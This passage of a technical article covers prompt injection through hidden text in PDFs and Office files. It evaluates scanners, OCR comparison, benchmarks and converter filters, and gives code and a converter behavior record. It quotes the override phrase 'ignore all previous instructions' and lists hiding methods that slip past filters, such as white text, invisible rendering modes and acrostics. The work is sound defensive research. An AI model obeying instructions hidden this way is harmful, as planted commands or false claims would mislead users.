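The perfect detection rate on real documents is less impressive than it looks because Murray found most of them by searching Google for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on the tool's list. Similarly, the false-alarm rate is low because the tool runs OCR only on text that already resembles a prompt, so a hidden sentence about a safety audit would probably never reach the OCR step.

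To catch false claims, a pipeline has to compare every page. The following function does this with PyMuPDF and Tesseract, and works with text from any converter:

```python
import re
from collections import Counter

def words(text):
    return Counter(re.findall(r"\w+", text.lower()))

def compare_with_page(page, extracted):
    ocr = page.get_textpage_ocr(dpi=300, full=True)
    visible = words(page.get_text(textpage=ocr))
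    received = words(extracted)
    return received - visible, visible - received
```

The first result contains words the model would receive but a reader can't see, and the second contains words the converter lost. PhantomLint checks only the first direction, so it can't find omissions. If a page shows "The PX-4 pump is rated for 80 psi." and hides "It passed an independent safety audit.", the first result should contain the six words of the hidden sentence.

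Counting words can't detect a change in their order. "Client indemnifies Contractor" has the same words as "Contractor indemnifies Client", so both results would be empty. PhantomLint's comparison has the same weakness.

OCR errors also make the comparison harder. If the page shows $1,000 and the extracted text has $7,000, the difference could be an attack or a misread digit. A rule that ignores single-character differences would reduce false alarms but let an attack like this through. It is safer to tolerate small differences in ordinary words but hold any page where the numbers don't match.

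A pipeline can also skip the comparison and give the model only the OCR text. Liu and Ming consider reading rendered pages the strongest defense against PDFs of this kind, as long as the platform does it for every file. Gemini's web chat apparently did it only for shorter files.

### Scanning the file's structure

Rendering is slow, so Liu and Ming built a scanner that reads the PDF's objects instead. It looks for features that can make the extracted text differ from the visible page, such as ActualText, rendering modes that paint nothing, layers that are turned off, and fonts without a reliable character table. A false claim and a hidden command trigger the same rules because the scanner doesn't look for particular words.

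On academic papers, the scanner took under 0.3 seconds per PDF on average. Rendering the same papers with Poppler and reading them with Tesseract took over 20 seconds each.

The researchers ran the scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers, and treated both collections as harmless. It flagged these shares:

| What the rule looks for | Web PDFs | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Text that replaces visible words | 0.46% | 0.02% |
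| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Ambiguous reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Fonts with missing information | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The scanner marks some findings as high confidence when the structure closely matches a known attack. No reading-order finding reached that level, because tables and multi-column pages are ambiguous in ordinary files too. All the font findings reached it, but the label is misleading for academic papers because LaTeX, the typesetting system that many researchers use, often embeds fonts without a character table. Liu and Ming inspected a random sample of 30 font findings, and all were harmless.

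These rates describe false alarms, and there is less evidence on missed attacks. The rules catch all 25 of the researchers' test files, but the researchers wrote each rule to catch the gap in its file. The scanner flagged five of seven samples from someone else's attack toolkit. It missed zero-width characters and text in metadata, neither of which it covers. The paper's reviewers also objected that users can't adjust the rules to accept more missed attacks in exchange for fewer false alarms, and that a flagged feature doesn't make a file dangerous to give to a model.

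A trained detector can make that trade because it produces a score. *CrackedPDFs*, a benchmark from July 2026, tests such detectors on 29,322 one-page PDFs generated from 4,983 base documents. A third of the files contain a hidden instruction. The harmless files include close matches to the injected ones, made from the same base documents, so a detector can't succeed by recognizing a template.

The benchmark's main detector combines the file's structure with its extracted text. On 2,919 files it hadn't trained on, it caught 971 of 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones, or 4%. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.960 out of 1. Models that used only the structure scored 0.502 and 0.651. PromptGuard, which received only the extracted text, scored 0.390 and caught about a quarter of the attacks.

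Another text-only model got a perfect score, but it had partly learned to recognize marker words that the benchmark's software puts around each hidden message. A real attacker wouldn't include those words. This is a good reason to ask how a vendor produced the test files behind a detector's advertised accuracy.

The main detector also did badly on some hiding methods that were missing from its training data. With acrostics, which spell out a message through selected letters of other text, it scored the injected file higher than its harmless partner in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Every hidden message in the benchmark was an instruction, so the results don't measure how well the detector would find a false certification.

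### Rebuilding the visible view from the format's rules

Word and Excel files usually record what is hidden and how a number should look, so a program can work out most of the visible text without rendering the file. Li's Prism does this in five steps:

1. Collect every piece of text in the file, including headers, footers and cells.
2. Remove what the default view hides. A footer stays only if the body refers to it.
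3. Convert stored values to displayed ones, so that 1,000,000 becomes $1,000 in the budget example.
4. Put the text in the order that the format prescribes.
5. Join the pieces into the final text.

Prism removes the hidden "un" in its second step, before it joins the runs in the last step, so the output contains "authorized". Prism corrected all 28 new attack files that Li created for it, and three models that received its output were misled in none of 84 answers. In the Word and Excel marker files, it returned none of the 17 hidden markers and all 10 visible Word markers. It doesn't yet cover text in Excel charts or printed headers.

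These steps take about 0.5 milliseconds per file, compared with 63 for MarkItDown, but they can't determine the order of text boxes on a slide. For such cases, Prism renders the document with both LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, has a vision model read the two images, and reports any disagreement, which takes about 12 seconds. Li estimates that 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word files and nearly all presentations would need this check.

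Prism can replace the converter or check its output. Replacing the converter gives better protection when the organization controls the pipeline. Checking the output suits coding agents, which choose their own tools, but it is more lenient. The check ignores changes in the order of whole lines so that it doesn't flag slides whose boxes are stored out of order. It therefore misses the reversed indemnity clause if each of the clause's boxes counts as a line.

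In checking mode, Prism flagged 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%). Some of the flagged files did contain text outside the slide, so Prism had detected a real difference, though nobody had planted the text. With so few files, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%.

### Filters built into a converter

The simplest option is a converter that filters hidden text itself. OpenDataLoader, an open-source PDF converter, has four such filters and turns them all on by default:

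| Filter name | What it should remove |
|---|---|
| hidden-text | Text that isn't visible on the page |
| off-page | Text beyond the page's edge |
| tiny | Text too small to read |
| hidden-ocg | Text in layers that are off |

The `content_safety_off` argument turns off one or more of the converter's filters. In *Stopping Hidden Threats*, a post promoting the converter, Julia advises doing this only for fully trusted sources and claims that the filters leave just what a real reader would see.

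Liu and Ming's results contradict that claim. In their test, the default filters removed three of 11 kinds of hidden text: near-zero font size, zero height, and text in a layer that is off. The other eight got through:

- white text
- transparent text
- text covered by a shape
- text outside the clipping path
- text beyond the page's edge
- extremely squeezed text
- text in rendering mode 3
- text in rendering mode 7

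The converter should have removed two of those eight easily, since its documentation says it removes transparent and off-page text. A later version may work better, or the test files may have fallen outside the filters' thresholds. A team should test the defaults by putting a marker string in each of these places before relying on them.

The filters don't check whether the extracted words match the visible ones, so false letters from a misleading font table still got through. The text of two multi-column test pages also came out in the wrong order. The tested version of OpenDataLoader ignored ActualText, but newer versions have an option to use the PDF's own structure tree, and anyone who turns it on should test ActualText again.

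A built-in filter normally removes text without showing the user what it removed. Elysia Tools' *PDF Prompt Injection Scanner* finds the removed text by running OpenDataLoader with all its filters on, then again with one filter off at a time. Any extra text in a later run is text that the disabled filter had removed. A pipeline can use the same method to show reviewers the hidden sentence and why it was flagged. The comparison won't reveal white text that every filter missed, because that text appears in all the runs.

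### When the visible page is itself uncertain

Each of these checks depends on a clear line between what a reader can and can't see, but small text becomes readable gradually as it grows. OneOffTech says half-point letters look like a speck of dust or a thin line. Prism's rules missed a half-point sentence in Li's tests, while PhantomLint made the opposite mistake when it raised a false alarm over small print. A pipeline could drop text below two points and label text between two and five points, which a determined reader might still make out.

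OCR can also detect text that people can't see. Tesseract read letters in a shade of white one step away from the page's own, so hidden text counted as visible. Murray's tool therefore blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR on them.

Viewers can also display the same document differently. One user reported that PDF.js, the viewer in Firefox, displayed elements of a PDF that Okular and ImageMagick left out. If a check uses a different program from the one reviewers use, it could pass text that nobody in the organization can see. Rendering with the reviewers' program avoids most of this problem, and a second renderer can catch some of the rest.

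Legitimate invisible text, such as the OCR layer in a scanned PDF, is the most common complication. In a PyMuPDF forum thread, a user with about 100,000 documents asked for an efficient way to find the ones with hidden text and was told there wasn't one, short of excluding every PDF with an OCR layer. Comparing the layer with the page image works better than a structural scan, because a legitimate layer contains roughly the same words as the image. A strict comparison will still flag many scans because of mistakes in old OCR layers, but for those the pipeline can use the new OCR text from the comparison.

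### What 10,000 files would involve

Suppose a company receives 10,000 PDFs from outside and 1% of them contain planted text, about the rate in the résumé data. That makes 100 planted files and 9,900 harmless ones. The published rates give these estimates:

| Check | Planted files flagged | Harmless files flagged | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Ming's scanner, hidden and replacement text only | Up to 100 | Up to 93 | Under 50 minutes |
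| Liu and Ming's scanner, all rules | Up to 100 | Up to 268 | Under 50 minutes |
| PhantomLint | Mainly those that resemble prompts | About 9 | 5 to 8 days |
| CrackedPDFs detector | Up to 100 | About 397 | Not reported |

The scanner rows add together the rates for web PDFs, so they count a file twice if it breaks two rules. The times assume that files are processed one after another, and they were measured on different computers. The figures for planted files are optimistic because they assume attacks like the ones each tool has already encountered.

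PhantomLint has by far the fewest false alarms. But most of the flagged résumés hid keywords and no command, and if the 100 planted files were like them, PhantomLint might find only about ten.

With the first option, someone would have to review up to 193 files, about half of them planted, which would take roughly six and a half hours at two minutes each. With the CrackedPDFs detector, they would have to review nearly 500 files, which would take about 17 hours. The type of document matters as much as the tool. If all the PDFs were academic papers, the scanner's font rule alone would flag about 670 harmless files.

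Office files are harder to review by hand. If hidden text is as common as in Li's sample, about 700 of 10,000 Word files would contain it, and nearly all of it would be harmless. Prism's 2.6% rate would suggest only 260 flags, but it comes from a small collection in which hidden text may have been rarer. Holding all 700 files for review would take more than 23 hours at two minutes each. Dropping the hidden runs requires no review, and Prism can process the whole set in about a second, apart from the seven hours needed to render 21% of the files.

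The fastest thorough way to check PDFs is to run the scanner on all of them and OCR only those it flags, which is close to how Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner. At 20 seconds per file, OCR takes a little over an hour for the 193 flagged files, compared with more than 55 hours for all 10,000. OCR should clear many of the harmless files before anyone has to open them.

A file the scanner misses never reaches the OCR step. Running OCR on 300 random unflagged files gives some protection against this and takes another hour and 40 minutes. If the scanner missed all 100 planted files, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If it missed only ten, the sample would probably include none.

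## What converter documentation leaves out, and what to record instead

A team that knows which hidden layers its converter emits can focus its checks on those layers. The converter's documentation usually covers only some of them, and the details are scattered across READMEs, option lists and class references.

### What eight tools document

The table shows where each tool's documentation covers four kinds of content. A dash means the point is unsettled, so a team should test it.

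| Tool | Invisible text | Comments | Revisions | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pdfminer.six | Not in the README | Not in the README | Not in the README | Not in the README |
| PyMuPDF | Constants page, for clipped and off-page text | Reference index | – | Document class reference |
| pypdf | – | User guide | – | User guide |
| Apache Tika | No setting on the PDF page | PDF settings page | PDF and Office settings pages, with no default for Word deletions | Page on metadata fields |
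| MarkItDown | Not in the README | Not in the README | Not in the README | README, for images and audio |
| Docling | Not in the README; a layer in the schema | Not in the README; a field in the schema | Not in the README | "Coming soon" in the README |
| Unstructured | In a code change, for PDFs | – | – | – |
| pandoc | No setting for hidden Word text | Manual, under "--track-changes" | Manual, under "--track-changes" | – |

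A README can imply that a converter extracts hidden text without saying so. Shinyama and Marsman (2026), in *pdfminer-six 20260107*, write that the library takes a page's text "directly from the sourcecode of the PDF". Someone who knows that PDF source can hold unpainted text could infer that the library extracts it too, but most people choosing a library don't know this about PDFs. pdfminer.six's *Topics* covers layout analysis and rotated characters but has no entry on visibility.

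A converter may also process content that its documentation doesn't mention. The November README in *docling 2.152.0*, by Auer, Dolfi and colleagues (2026), lists formats from email to video but doesn't mention comments. Yet according to CodeCut, Docling has attached a comments field to every text item since version 2.71.0, released in January.

Security notes in converter documentation mostly cover what the converter can access, rather than hidden text in the documents it converts. Pandoc's *A note on security* warns about a flaw in one PDF engine that lets an attacker make the server send requests to other systems, and it recommends running pandoc in a sandbox. An older copy of the note says that include directives in some input formats can pull other files from the server into the output, and that filters can do anything on the file system. MarkItDown's warning is also about access. A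 team can follow all this advice and still pass a hidden sentence to the model, because a sandbox limits what the converter can reach but doesn't change the document's text.

Documentation can be much clearer than this. UniDoc, which sells a library for Office files, explains that the library can list and resolve comments in a Word file, and that it can create tracked changes but not read them. It also explains that replies to a comment may come back empty if the program that wrote the file did not save the part that links them.

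Even a documented option may not cover every case. One pandoc user reported that comments attached to whole tables and table rows disappeared from the HTML output, although the command included "--track-changes=all".

### Why the gaps persist

The best-documented explanation is that a converter inherits the behavior of the library it wraps. py-pdf-parser's *Extracting Text From Figures* states that "PDFMiner.six and hence py-pdf-parser" leaves out text inside figures by default. In its example, a page has one sentence inside a figure and one outside, and only the outside sentence appears until the caller sets the all_texts parameter. A marker file for any pdfminer-based converter should therefore include a marker inside a figure. Most wrappers have more inherited behavior to document than py-pdf-parser does. DepScope lists pdfminer.six, pdfplumber and the Office libraries among MarkItDown's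 dependencies, and a full account of MarkItDown's output would have to cover them all. Inheritance doesn't account for speaker notes, however, because a wrapper has to request them.

The PDF standard lets the drawn page and the extracted text differ, as Liu and Ming note. A library can therefore return hidden text and have no deviation from the standard to report. This explanation is weaker for Office files, because the specification fixes most display rules and the libraries don't apply them.

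Issue trackers and changelogs show that some users want converters to keep hidden content. In Docling's *Extracting user comments from office documents* (2025), a user complained that by ignoring comments "the output loses important context". Docling's maintainers merged a comments field the following January and extended it so that a comment can point to an exact stretch of text. Dedoc's *Changelog* (2026) lists the extraction of comments from Word files and notes from PDFs as new features, and Tensorlake, a commercial service, advertises that its output keeps deleted text and reviewers' comments.

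This demand, or the tools' origins in search, archiving and accessibility, may explain what the documentation omits, but this is only an inference. It is a reasonable one for Tika, which many search systems use. An archivist looking for every file that mentions a name would want the hidden mentions too, and would have little use for a warning that the converter finds them.

That benchmarks reward completeness is also an inference, and the evidence is mixed. In the slide deck *Docling The Open Source Document AI Engine*, Vagenas, a Docling maintainer, criticizes other output as "incomplete", with image content missing, but also marks "undesired page headers" as an error. By that standard, the best output is clean body text, and a converter could score well while dropping a pressure limit printed at the top of every page. Complaints about MarkItDown's PDF output similarly concern lost headings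 and tables. A benchmark of ordinary documents, which contain no planted text, can't penalize a converter for emitting it.

Maintainers seem to decide case by case whether the behavior is a bug, and there is no general policy to cite either way. Li writes that hidden injection in Office files is "not a parsing bug", but that is a researcher's opinion. The closest thing to a maintainer's ruling is in the MuPDF report about the OSHA percentage, where a developer decided that returning the ActualText followed the standard. By contrast, PyMuPDF4LLM drops transparent text by default, and Docling's developers classed a change to the handling of speaker notes as a fix.

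Maintainers' limited time probably contributes to these omissions too. Shinyama and Marsman warn of "limited maintainer availability" and advise anyone with a problem to submit the solution themselves. A team that has tested pdfminer.six with marker files could submit the missing sentence for the project's README.

### Who is responsible for visibility

One view is that the application should handle visibility because the converter doesn't know what the text is for. A contract reviewer needs to see deleted clauses, which a public help desk must never show. Some users want converters to make fewer such decisions. The user behind the request on Good First Issue had already selected the right content from a web page, but Docling sorted the text before the first heading into the furniture layer. The user asked for a setting that would leave such sorting to the application.

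This is a good argument against converters that silently delete content, but it does little to justify returning everything as one string. An application can't filter on information that the converter has thrown away, and can recover it only by opening the original file again with another program.

The two positions are compatible if the converter reports hidden content and the application decides what to do with it. Docling comes closer to this than the complaint suggests, since it keeps the web text in the document object and a caller can export the furniture layer. Tensorlake's HTML puts deletions, insertions and comments in separate tags, so one application can show them and another can strip them. Liu and Ming also leave the decision to the pipeline, which in their view must determine which differences are legitimate and block unaudited changes.

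A converter can fairly be expected to report what it has already read. Passing on Word's hidden property takes almost no extra work, but a volunteer project may reasonably decline to detect covered text in a PDF. A line in the documentation saying so would at least tell application developers that they need their own check.

### A behavior record

Until converter documentation covers these things, a team can keep its own record of what its converter does. The example below uses invented results for an imaginary manufacturer whose assistant answers technicians' questions from the company's manuals and training slides.

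| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Converter | Docling 2.90.0, called directly |
| Wrapped libraries | python-docx and python-pptx; exact versions in the lock file |
| Settings | Markdown export with the body and furniture layers |
| Visible view | Word print layout; PowerPoint slide show |
| Test date | April 20, 2026 |
| Next test | Before any upgrade or change of settings, and by July 20 at the latest |

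| Location | Marker in the output | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Word footer | Present | Keep; footers hold pressure limits |
| Hidden Word text | Present, no label | Hold the file for its owner |
| Word comment | Missing | Leave out |
| Tracked insertion in Word | Missing | Refuse files with open changes |
| Speaker notes | Present, no label | Keep; trainers write instructions there |
| Off-slide text box | Present, no label | Delete from a copy before conversion |
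| Title property | Missing | Leave out |
| Embedded spreadsheet | Not tested | Assume that its text gets through |

The policy column lets a later reader tell which results the team intended. Comments and tracked insertions are both missing from the output. The team is content to lose the comments, but a lost insertion could leave a manual without a new safety step. The policies also depend on who writes the files. If the assistant began to accept suppliers' slides, keeping the speaker notes would be a mistake, and the team would need a second record.

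A lock file lists the exact version of every installed package. Without one, a team that installs the same converter release on two dates may get different versions of the libraries it depends on, so the converter's version alone would not identify what was tested. For a hosted assistant, the product, plan and upload route replace the first three fields.

### Retesting after an upgrade

Docling 2.91.0, released three days after the date of the imaginary test, would change one of the test's results because it gives speaker notes their own layer. Under the recorded settings, the trainers' instructions would disappear from the Markdown, and the assistant would keep answering without them. The team would have to add the notes layer to its export to get them back. For a team that wanted footers and had been getting notes by accident, the same release would close a route for prompt injection.

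The change was easy to overlook. Docling's release notes list it as one of several fixes, between corrections for web pages and LaTeX files. In Docling's repository, the title of the code change is marked "fix(pptx)!", with an exclamation mark that commonly signals a change that may break existing code, but the release notes omit the mark. The version number rose only from 2.90.0 to 2.91.0, so anyone who retested only after major versions would also have missed the change.

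The same release also fixed a flaw in the LaTeX reader that could give a file access to paths it shouldn't reach, so a team that stayed on the old version to keep its notes would have missed that fix.

Few teams could read every set of release notes anyway. Docling had 72 further releases in the seven months after 2.91.0, or about one every three days. MarkItDown moves more slowly, with 22 versions between November 2024 and May 2026 by ecosyste.ms's count. It is more practical to turn the record into an automatic test that runs before each upgrade:

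```python
from docling.document_converter import DocumentConverter
from docling_core.types.doc.document import ContentLayer

LAYERS = {ContentLayer.BODY, ContentLayer.FURNITURE}
RECORD = {                                   # True = marker should appear
    "markers.docx": {"goripant": True,       # footer
                     "pedrolim": False},     # comment
    "markers.pptx": {"wexolund": True},      # speaker notes
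}

def test_behavior_record():
    for name, expected in RECORD.items():
        doc = DocumentConverter().convert(name).document
        text = doc.export_to_markdown(included_content_layers=LAYERS)
        found = {marker: marker in text for marker in expected}
        assert found == expected, (name, found)
```

With version 2.91.0, the test should fail on the speaker notes. It also fails when a marker appears that used to be missing. Dedoc's changelog lists a parameter for the new PDF notes but none for Word comments, so a team that upgrades could start receiving comments without having asked for them, and a test that checked only for lost text would still pass.

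When a result changes, the team has to decide whether to change the settings or the policy, and then update the record. It also has to deal with files it has already converted, since an index could hold last year's slides with their notes and this year's without them. If the team stores the converter's version with each chunk, it can find files converted by an older version and convert them again.
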